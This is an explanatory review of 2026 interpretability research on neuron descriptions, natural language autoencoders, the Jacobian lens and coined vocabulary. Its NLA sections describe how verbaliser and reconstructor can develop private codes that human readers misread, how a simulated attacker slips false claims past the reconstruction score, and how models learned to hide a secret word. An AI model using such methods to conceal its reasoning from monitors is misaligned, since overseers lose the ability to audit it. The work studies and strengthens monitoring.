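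The argument may hold for neurons but not for the rest of a network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, where compression is more necessary, but thinks superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. She also notes that the weight decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues found fewer active pieces than there were neurons.

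### What the new studies measured

Goodfire published the companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), in November. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, where each MLP block consists of many small groups of neurons called experts and a router selects a few of them for each token.

They first set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations to zero at every step. The loss rose by only 2.9 per cent, so most of what these neurons contribute comes from their strongest activations. They then grouped each neuron's activations by the neuron's role in the surrounding circuit. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others, although they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

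AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways:

- A language model used a description to judge whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the comparison was random text.
- A simulator used the description to predict a neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of a deleted neuron undid 73 per cent of the damage that could be undone.
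- The agents wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 73 per cent is the share of the best possible reduction in loss that the simulation achieves. If deleting a neuron raises the loss by 12 units and the best possible replacement would then lower it by 10, a simulation that lowers it by 7.3 scores 73 per cent. This measure is more demanding than a correlation, because a prediction counts only to the extent that it lowers the model's loss. The texts written from the descriptions are also strong evidence, since a description that only fitted the examples in a corpus would be a poor guide to writing better ones.

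Two weeks later, Anthropic published a study from its fellows programme on what neurons add to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An older kind of automatic description, which describes when the neuron is active, does not mention John. From the inputs alone, the neuron seems to combine two unrelated subjects, but its effect is the same in both.

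An MLP neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector. If that vector stood for two unrelated concepts, the neuron would add both every time. Shone and Dunlap found two unrelated concepts in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's vector keeps roughly the same meaning when they move its output to most other layers. But these results concern what a neuron outputs, not when it becomes active. A neuron that adds only "John" may still become active in situations that no short phrase covers, and knowing that it adds "John" does not help anyone predict them.

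### How hard were the tests?

Random text is an easy test of a description. Suppose a neuron responds to mentions of Colorado. Most random passages don't mention any American state, so the description "American states" would do almost as well as "Colorado". Passages about Utah and Wyoming would distinguish the two descriptions. Huang and colleagues ran this kind of test, trying "Thursday" on a neuron described as "days of the week". The descriptions did much worse in their tests, though both the model and the descriptions were older.

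A judge with 95 per cent accuracy can also be wrong about most of the passages it flags if the neuron is rarely active. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge is wrong 5 per cent of the time on both active and inactive passages. Among a million passages, the judge would flag 950 of the 1,000 that activate the neuron and 49,950 that don't. Fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged passages would activate the neuron, so an auditor who searched a large body of text with this description would mostly find false alarms.

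Strong activations are the easiest to describe, as the experiments with pictures of image units showed. Tigges and colleagues found the same in their model, and they defend the focus on strong activations by showing that the model depends on them most. That is a good argument about the average case, but an average rise of 2.9 per cent in the loss could hide a large effect on a few unusual texts. The neuron for Colorado is also partly real. The study describes one with a rare second role involving tornadoes, which a search of its most typical examples could easily miss.

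The number of neurons with "one job" depends on how strong a response must be to count. Cammarata acknowledges this and warns against reading too much into the 90 per cent figure. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it has one job if weak responses are ignored and several related jobs if they are included. Some jobs that looked unrelated turned out to signal that the next word would be "boat", which his tool had missed because it only looked at earlier text. Better tools might therefore raise the count of neurons with one job, while including weaker responses would lower it.

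Sparsity may also look different in other models. On LessWrong, an online forum for discussion of AI, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first of Goodfire's experiments on 23 open models. They allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss and counted how many neurons each model needed per token:

| Model family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
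|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent as the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose twentyfold.

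The group also noticed that Goodfire had left untouched one expert that is always active. When that expert's neurons are counted, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons, not 7.8 per cent. When the group ranked all the neurons together, 12 per cent were enough. The model is therefore less sparse than Goodfire's figure suggested, but still fairly sparse. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how tokens were sorted before reaching an expert. The group has not checked whether this is also true of the model Goodfire used.

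The choice of texts may matter most. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a LessWrong reply of 14 November, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts Goodfire had used and listed some that might be harder: patterns a model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards. testingthewaters also proposed a standard that an explanation should tell us more about the model's behaviour than reading the prompt does. Given what happened with unit 221, it would be risky to assume that a description based on ordinary text still holds for the kinds of text on that list.

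### If only the naming costs precision

A learned dictionary replaces an activation with an approximation, and no label can restore what the approximation leaves out. An MLP block, however, computes with its neurons, so a complete list of their activations and weights reproduces the block's output exactly. Dividing the block into neurons therefore loses no fidelity. The analyst loses precision only by ignoring weak activations or replacing numbers with words.

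These losses are easier to deal with because researchers can measure them one neuron at a time, as Tigges and colleagues did, and can improve a bad description without changing the division into parts. If the description of the Colorado neuron omits its rare role in tornadoes, for example, they can add it. But when a dictionary has no direction for a concept, they have to train another dictionary, which might also lack one.

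But the 73 per cent figure is for replacing one neuron at a time. Replacing a whole layer with simulated activations would combine thousands of errors, and we cannot infer their combined effect from the single-neuron figure.

An exact account is also longer. For the largest Gemma 3 model, it needs 286,000 neurons per token, while Anthropic's transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku used only 235 features but introduced some error. The models and standards differ, so the comparison is rough, but 286,000 descriptions are too many for a person to read to understand one word. An analyst studying one behaviour may need far fewer. The inneratom-ai group credits the research lab Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both small and faithful.

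A good description of every neuron also does not give a good description of every concept. The "singular" direction in the four-word example combined two neurons, and an analyst with perfect labels for both would still have to find that combination. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally stand for related concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, and used them to detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which can learn a combination directly without naming it.

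## Can an activation be translated into free text without distortion?

A description of a neuron covers one small part of a network, and a single activation can involve thousands of such parts. Several groups have therefore trained language models to turn a whole activation into English. Free text has no fixed vocabulary and can express how several things are related. But language models write fluently even when they have no information about the activation, so researchers need to check that the text depends on it.

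### From activation to text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two language models as a pair, called a natural language autoencoder (NLA). The verbaliser writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If it succeeds, the description must contain much of the information in the activation.

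Both models start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser gets a fixed prompt to write four or five short pieces of text about a vector, with the activation in place of one token. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map turns its last activation into the reconstruction. The researchers scale every activation to length 1, so the description doesn't have to convey the activation's original length.

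Training has two stages:

1. **Summaries.** The verbaliser has never met an activation in place of a word, so at first it writes nonsense. The researchers cut ordinary texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be keeping track of there. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. The FVE is then about 0.3 to 0.4.
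2. **Reinforcement learning.** The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each one. The smaller the error, the higher the reward, and training makes well-rewarded descriptions more likely. Meanwhile the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. A penalty based on the KL divergence keeps the verbaliser's writing close to the style it learned from the summaries.

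If two descriptions of the same activation lead to squared errors of 0.3 and 0.5, training favours the first, even if it is false and the second is true. The reward also doesn't require readable text, which is why the summaries and the penalty are needed. In early runs without the summaries, the text sometimes became garbled while the FVE continued to rise.

By the end of training, NLAs trained on three Claude models had an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8, so 20 to 40 per cent of the variance was lost when activations were translated into text and back. The method also requires a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. A description can run to about 500 tokens, so describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

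An activation oracle, a related kind of model, receives an activation together with a question, such as what language the text is in, and writes an answer. Training one requires activations for which researchers already know the right answers. Oracles are convenient when an analyst knows what to ask, but the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned some of their verbalisers into oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by 10 per cent. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented a reason involving how memorable a brand name was. An NLA receives no question, so if its description mentions Russian, a question cannot have suggested it.

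### What the descriptions contain

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions with five evaluations in which they knew some of the information an activation should hold. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, though some gains were small. On a classification test, for example, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83 to 86 per cent. These results show that training makes the descriptions more informative. But a reader with the original text would probably do well on all five evaluations, so the results don't show that the descriptions reveal anything hidden.

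Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide better evidence of hidden information. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to guess a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or an essayist's native language, wording each question in 32 ways. With almost every wording, the model guessed better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The activations therefore held information that the model failed to use when asked directly. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so descriptions have less to add in such tests on capable models.

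Because the verbaliser and reconstructor train together, they could also develop a private code, in which words carry information that a human reader would miss or misread. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. The FVE fell much more when they shortened the descriptions or removed contradictions, but these changes also remove information.

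In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï reached a similar result with a published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. A model from outside the pair reworded the descriptions without changing their meaning. The median rewrite moved the reconstruction 2.1 per cent as far as substituting a description of another activation would. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2 per cent as far, so the pair relies somewhat on word order. About 5 per cent of the rewrites moved it more than 25 per cent as far, and a reader could not have identified these from their wording.

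Private codes can still arise from ordinary NLA training. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small NLAs on stories and market scenes built from templates, so every fact was known. In all five runs, the reconstructor came to depend on false wording. For example, a verbaliser might write "red" whenever an object is blue, and the reconstructor would learn to decode "red" as blue. The reconstruction would be good, but a person reading the text would get the wrong colour. Dingeto then substituted a separately trained reconstructor, which could make little use of the false words but still relied on the true ones. This replacement test would be worth running on any NLA before people rely on its wording.

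### Invented details

Many false claims in NLA descriptions are confabulations. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description included the false claim that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of a Korean dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that confabulations were common and that their rate stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the text.

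Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found a worse pattern when they trained new NLAs for three open models with the original method. The share of unsupported claims rose as the reconstructions improved. In four published NLAs, between 76 and 93 per cent of claims had no support in the source text or contradicted it. The two studies examined different models and used different language models as judges, so the share of unsupported claims may stay flat in some NLAs and rise in others.

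In one of Lek and colleagues' examples, the text explains that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA correctly describes the text as giving a person's real name, but the names it offers are Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Two of these surnames look a little like "Grizzell", so the description may preserve some trace of the spelling.

Dingeto's work suggests why training does not remove such errors. He changed 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from a published NLA, one at a time, and the reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2 per cent of them. The true figure is probably higher, because the method missed many cases where the activation was known to hold the information. Probes on the same activations recovered specific facts only about a third as well as the general topic. Many of the details were probably missing from the activation,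 so the verbaliser had to fill them in, and training barely penalised errors in them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens. They compared the descriptions of the last ten tokens in each text and found that recurring claims were more often true. When they deleted claims one by one, losing a true claim harmed the reconstruction more on average than losing a false one, but the results were too noisy to judge any single claim. A recurring claim can still be false, because neighbouring activations can be so similar that the verbaliser makes the same error on each.

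### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

A person can check a claim about the text by reading it, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an intervention to check a claim about what the model is doing. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model's second line ended in "rabbit". The NLA's description at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, mentioned a rabbit several times.

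The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, and also "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor then turned both versions into activations. The difference between them gives a direction, which the researchers added to the model's activation at the line break:

*Δ = reconstruction of the edited text − reconstruction of the original text*
*new h = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖*

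The constant *α* sets the strength of the change. Taking the difference has the advantage that errors common to both reconstructions cancel out.

With a large enough *α*, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time. In other cases the model wrote odd lines, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on the older Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning. The plan in Opus may therefore lie mainly in another layer or be spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction may be too inaccurate to replace the real activation.

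A second experiment tested whether adding something like "mouse" to an activation does more than make the word "mouse" more likely. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the description so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, and added the resulting difference at a single token of the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit had changed only words for rewards and penalties. However, the behaviour varied with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

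Both experiments show that researchers can use NLA text to locate something that influences the model's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also take the experiment with numbers as evidence that the model has a belief about the situation. Šekrst and Geld point out that the added direction might work like an extra line in the prompt telling the model that even numbers are penalised. A record of the instructions, or a tendency towards certain answers, would respond to the edit as a belief would.

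### Right activation, wrong description

Šekrst and Geld's wider objection is that a text can identify an activation without describing it correctly. Their example is a description with two claims: a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to find the right activation from those words alone. If so, the score might hardly change if the second claim were deleted or replaced with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class.

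They accept that a claim about purpose can move the reconstruction. But the claim is then credited for moving the reconstruction closer to the activation, which a false claim can also do. They see the same pattern in the deletion experiment, where false claims related to the text mattered more to the reconstruction than unrelated ones. That experiment also tested only claims about the text, so we can't use it to determine whether true claims about the model's processing improve the reconstruction more than false ones.

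This problem is more serious for some activations than for others. If softening bad news changes the activation a lot, a description that mentions it should improve the reconstruction, and one that gives the wrong purpose should make it worse. The score is a poor guide to whether a description is true mainly when the purpose barely changes the activation, or when true and false descriptions would produce almost identical reconstructions. Researchers have to find out by experiment how common such cases are.

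In *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) replaced the summaries in the first stage of training with implausible statements. The resulting NLA, mentioned earlier, reconstructed activations almost as well as the ordinary version, but a language model rated 99.3 per cent of its statements implausible at the end of training. The ordinary version did little better, with its share of plausible statements falling from 21 per cent after the first stage to 7.6 per cent after reinforcement learning.

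Denamganaï tested the distinction more directly, on 40 conversations. The test feeds an NLA's description and rival descriptions of the same activation to the reconstructor, and the description that gives the reconstruction closest to the real activation wins. This setup favours the NLA, because the reconstructor was trained with the verbaliser and the comparison uses the real activation, which a human reader would not have.

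| Rival description | How often the NLA's own description won |
|---|---|
| Description of another activation | 100% (320 of 320) |
| Same description with one claim made false | 60.2% |
| Same description with one word swapped mechanically | 48% to 51% |

The figure of 60.2 per cent comes from 35 conversations and has a standard error of 6.7 points. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 47.1 to 72.8, so the result is compatible with guessing, which would give 50 per cent. In one conversation, the false claim came from changing only "trademark" to "copyright". Falsifying two or four claims made little difference.

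The geometry helps to explain this. The reconstruction normally misses the real activation by an angle of about 22 degrees. Changing one word moves the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to that error, so the error barely grows. Similarly, someone who is 22 kilometres south of a town and walks 1.6 kilometres east ends up √(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 kilometres away. The false claims increased the error by about the same amount, 0.06 degrees on average. Light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, much more than the false claims did.

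The test covers only one published NLA and one token position in each conversation. All the altered claims were about what the conversation contained, so anyone could check them by reading it. Denamganaï did not test claims about the model's plans or intentions, and the judge might do better or worse with those.

Denamganaï also assumes that the NLA's original description is true. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6 per cent of the claims from a published NLA for the same model lacked support. Some comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, where even a perfect judge would have no reason to prefer the original. If half the claims were true before they were altered, a judge who was right 70 per cent of the time on that half and guessed on the other half would score 60 per cent. The result shows that the reconstruction score is a poor test of single claims, but the score may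 be a better test than the result suggests.

### Changing what the reward measures

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the NLA's reconstructor, which has to output a single vector. As a result, informative text may earn no reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the description is "horizontal". This rules out half the possibilities. But if the reconstructor outputs (1, 0), its squared error is 0 or 4, which averages 2. Without the description, the same output gives errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2.

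Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a copy of the activation with random noise added, and trains it to work out the noise. If the noisy copy is (0.6, 0.5), the original could easily have been (1, 0) or (0, 1). The word "horizontal" now settles the matter, so it earns a reward. The full reward adds up the errors over many levels of noise. Lek and colleagues compared the share of unsupported claims:

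| Model | Published NLA | Retrained with the original method | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful as the retrained NLAs' for classifying the source text, with scores within one percentage point. For two of the three models, they were slightly worse for predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask a question. Most of Flow-NLA's benefit comes from preventing the rise in false claims during reinforcement learning, and well over half of its claims remained unsupported. The new reward still depends on predicting the activation and doesn't check claims against the text.

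Bazzani and Mossing do check claims during training. After the usual 500 rounds of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B, they added 50 more in which Claude Opus 4.8 rewarded claims it could verify and penalised false ones. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. The NLA became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had added to the activations, but its other scores did not drop meaningfully.

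With this supervision throughout training, the verbaliser learned to avoid errors by being vague. One source text was about a Korean language programme and gift cards from Cornell. The ordinary NLA produced text about Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The supervised one described an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is less likely to be false but omits almost every specific detail. A low rate of false claims is therefore a good sign only if the descriptions are still informative.

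### More input, and the effect of long training

An ordinary NLA reads one layer at one token, so its description can't include information stored elsewhere. Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbaliser activations from 28 layers at once. It became better at describing concepts inserted at an early layer and at revealing a secret word that some models had learned to hide. A learned summary of the activations at earlier tokens helped it date historical prose but made little difference to other tasks.

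They also saved computation by describing the average of up to 256 neighbouring activations. Whether this works depends on how the information is spread across the activations. The secret word showed up mainly at the start of the model's answer, so averaging diluted it. Signs that the model had made up a record appeared throughout the invented passage, and averaging made them easier to detect until the averaging window became longer than the passage.

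Extra input can also encourage copying. One NLA received the activations of 12 consecutive tokens, and its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the source text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. Copied text can help the reconstructor, but it is of little use to an auditor, who already has the source. The copying did not clearly harm this NLA's scores, though the researchers recognized that it could become a problem.

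More training is not always better either. Every evaluation improved greatly in the first 100 rounds, but the results then diverged:

- Scores for revealing the secret word and for describing inserted concepts continued to rise for most of the training.
- Scores for dating historical prose and for naming the technique behind a mathematical answer fell, even though the reconstructions were still improving.
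- Scores for judging whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer stopped improving.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the reward gradually replaces information useful to an auditor with information more useful for rebuilding the activation. The scores that stopped improving may instead have done so because the activations hold little information about what the model would have answered without the hint. A rising FVE is therefore a poor guide to when training should stop. Their results come from a single model with 8 billion weights, and the balance could differ in a larger one.

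### Training the model to be checkable

All these repairs change the NLA. Dingeto argues for changing the model under study, so that a probe can check what the verbaliser writes. His method, RECAP, adds small linear predictors to the model during training:

*total loss = language-modelling loss + w × prediction loss*

The predictors must recover chosen facts from an activation, such as which words occurred shortly before, and the constant *w* sets how much their accuracy counts in training. The model therefore learns to store those facts in a form that a linear probe can read. After training, Dingeto discards the predictors and fits new probes, in case the model had only adapted to the old ones.

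In the artificial stories and market scenes, new NLAs then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, the private codes disappeared, and the model's loss rose by only 0.001. The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small real language model. New probes detected the 64 chosen words from the activation with an AUROC of at least 0.95, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 in a version trained without RECAP. But much of this information did not reach the text. When the verbaliser stated that one of the words had occurred, it was right only about 45 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent without RECAP.

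Dingeto therefore recommends treating the verbaliser's text as a proposal and checking it with the probe. The probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without RECAP. He also simulated an attacker who replaces a true word in a description with a false one, choosing the word that harms the reconstruction score least. This removed about 87 per cent of the penalty for the false claim. The probe still detected the false words with an AUROC of 0.952, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than guessing.

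This protection covers only facts that someone has chosen in advance, and the probe had no advantage on other words. Increasing the number of words to 512 raised the model's loss by 0.14 to 0.20, much more than 64 words did. The protection also wears off within a few hundred steps of further training unless the predictors stay in place. A probe can show only what an activation stores, and in one of Dingeto's tests, altering the activation that held the chosen facts barely affected the model's behaviour.

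Claims about what an activation does still need to be tested by intervention, and Šekrst and Geld suggest adapting the rhyme experiment to do this. An analyst would edit one claim in the description and run the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score doesn't support the claim, and the analyst should mark it as unverified. If it does change, the analyst can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and see whether the output changes as the claim predicts. The analyst would also list claims about what the activation does separately from details that only identify it. But a failed test would be hard to interpret, because even the rabbit edit worked only about half the time.

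## Do models use concepts that have no words, and would new words help?

Every description in English, from a one-word label to an NLA's paragraph, relies on English having words for what the model represents. If a model uses a concept that nobody has named, a description has to approximate it or become very long. Researchers disagree about how common such concepts will be in capable models, and some propose inventing words for them.

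### Shared or alien concepts

AI alignment theorist John Wentworth expects different learners to share most concepts. His natural abstraction hypothesis starts from the fact that most details of an object have no effect on things far away. Someone walking through a park needs to know where a tree stands but not where each leaf is. The world determines which summary remains useful at a distance more than the observer does, so very different learners should arrive at similar summaries, including many of the concepts people already use.

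In 2024, Huh and colleagues compared which items different models treat as similar. They found that better language models matched image models more closely, even though one kind learns from text and the other from pictures. But the match reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1.

According to a 2019 account by Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, Chris Olah, by contrast, expected clarity to vary with a model's strength. He thought very simple models are easy to understand, while somewhat stronger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity for clean concepts. He expected models near human level to use crisp concepts that people recognise, but thought models that surpass people might use increasingly alien ones. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, also reject the idea that larger models will automatically close the gap between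 human and machine concepts. They grant that it may have narrowed while machines were catching up with people, but expect superhuman machines to widen it again.

The two views predict the same results for models weaker than people, so most of the evidence fits both. Chess is a better test because programs have long played it better than people. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* nevertheless found that many human chess concepts could be predicted accurately from its activations. This supports the first view, but probing for human concepts can't show what else the network represents.

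Whether a concept has a word also depends on whose vocabulary we mean. The waves in the network that learned modular addition match no everyday idea, but mathematicians had named them long before the network was trained.

### A lens made of words

In July 2026, Gurnee, who also worked on the line-break study, and colleagues at Anthropic presented a way to measure how much of an activation is tied to words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) calls it the Jacobian lens. The researchers calculate how a tiny change in an activation at one layer would change the model's final activations, at the same token and at every later one. They average this effect over many tokens in 1,000 texts. Leaving out a rescaling step and the conversion to probabilities, the formulas are

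*J = average of (change in a final activation / change in the activation at this layer)*
*lens scores = output weights × J × activation*

*J* is a grid of numbers, because each number in the activation can affect each number in the final activation. The output weights turn the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the activation makes the model more likely to output, now or later, in an average context.

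The lens averages effects across contexts, so it can miss a direction whose effects are large but cancel out. Suppose a small step along one direction raises the score for "spider" by 3, 1 and 2 in three contexts. The average is 2, so the lens connects this direction with "spider". A step along another direction raises the score by 6 in one context and lowers it by 3 in each of the other two. The effect is larger in size in every context, but the average is 0, so the lens does not connect this direction with "spider".

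For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so a mixture of enough lens directions could probably rebuild any activation, even one unrelated to words. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only short mixtures, usually of at most 25 directions, and subtract the variance that the same number of random directions would explain. By this measure, the word-linked part never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in an activation.

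### What the word-linked part does

A small share of the variance can still have a large effect on the output. To test this, the researchers took 90 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, such as "spider", and found a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens. They split each direction into a word-linked part, which typically held 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and a remainder. Then they exchanged one concept for another:

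| What the researchers exchanged | How often the answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| Word-linked part | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the word-linked part held at its original values | 6% |

The last row suggests that even the remainder acts mostly by changing the word-linked part in later layers.

In another test, they removed the ten strongest lens directions at every token across a range of layers, sparing any token the model was about to say. Some abilities hardly changed even with the widest range of layers, while others fell well below those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5:

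| Hardly affected | Badly affected |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Two-step reasoning |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Trivia questions without options |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Analogies and simple ciphers |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Translation and summaries |
| Picking the odd one out | Writing sonnets |

The model's performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its steps. The test removed only the strongest directions, so the abilities in the first column may still depend on weaker ones.

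Information that doesn't appear in the lens can still have an English name, so the experiments don't support the conclusion that 90 per cent of an activation consists of concepts without words. When Sonnet 4.5 breaks a line, no numbers appear in the lens, and exchanging counts in the forties for counts in the sixties doesn't move the break. When a user asks how long the line is, numbers do appear, and the same exchange changes the answer from "46" to "65". "The number of characters in the line" is a good English name for the count in both cases, but the model stores the count in a word-linked form only when it has to report it or reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lens with a sparse dictionary and found that the features outside the word-linked part were mostly about syntax and low-level bookkeeping.

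### What the lens cannot name

These results show that words matter in the model's reasoning, but not that the model reasons only in words. The lens can return only single tokens from the vocabulary. "Prompt injection", a trick that hides instructions in material the model reads, comes out as two separate tokens. A concept with no matching token may appear weakly across many tokens or not at all. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. An NLA can express such relations, but with a greater risk of confabulation.

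At some tokens and layers, the researchers could not interpret the list. The cause might be noise, a concept without a single-token name, or something meaningful that they failed to recognise. An alien concept would probably produce an uninterpretable list too, but nobody has yet worked out how many of these lists contain one.

Anthropic invited comment from the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose theory of consciousness inspired the study. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) suggest that the estimate of about 25 concepts active at once may be too high, because the method counts tokens and several tokens can describe one object or scene. Later analyses in the study itself point to about six unrelated ideas across the layers, with only one or two in any single layer.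 So the tokens may not be the units in which the model reasons.

Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, thinks it highly unlikely that concepts and tokens match one to one. For example, a model whose vocabulary splits numbers into digits could still have a single direction for twenty-two. In his commentary, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he accepts that the lens has found something significant but warns that it is easy to read too much into explanations made after the fact. He thinks the lens is more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

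Nanda's team repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, whose vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens, some of which stand for a whole phrase. On ambiguous sentences, such as a line that could be prose or verse, the lens returned Chinese tokens for "what does it mean" and "this sentence". Weakening the directions for these tokens seemed to make the model worse at working out the context. The result is preliminary, but it suggests that a larger vocabulary can reveal concepts that a smaller one doesn't. Nanda suspects that models with mainly English vocabularies have the same concept but lack a token for it, so the lens can't show it.

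In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens. In the original, some tokens contribute very noisy values to the average. The new version sorts activations into groups, calculates a separate *J* for each group, and learns how much weight to give each group, which mostly means discarding those with poor results. It finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, but it still returns tokens from the vocabulary, so it doesn't add names for concepts that have none.

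### Coining a word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose adding new words to the vocabulary. They argue that a good word is general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would rarely be useful, and the word "thing" applies to almost everything. They also hope that unfamiliar words will discourage people from assuming too much. When a neuron is labelled "sentiment", readers may suppose that the network sorts feelings as people do, whereas a new word would remind them that someone still has to find out.

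Their method adds one token to a model's vocabulary. Like every token, it has a starting list of numbers. Training adjusts only this list and leaves the rest of the model unchanged:

1. Write prompts that contain the new word, such as a request for a recipe followed by "Give me a *w* answer".
2. Pair each prompt with one response that shows the intended concept and one that doesn't.
3. Adjust the numbers for *w* until the model prefers the first kind of response.

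People can combine the word with ordinary language in a prompt, for example by asking for an answer that is "not *w*". The model behaves exactly as it did before when the prompt doesn't contain the word.

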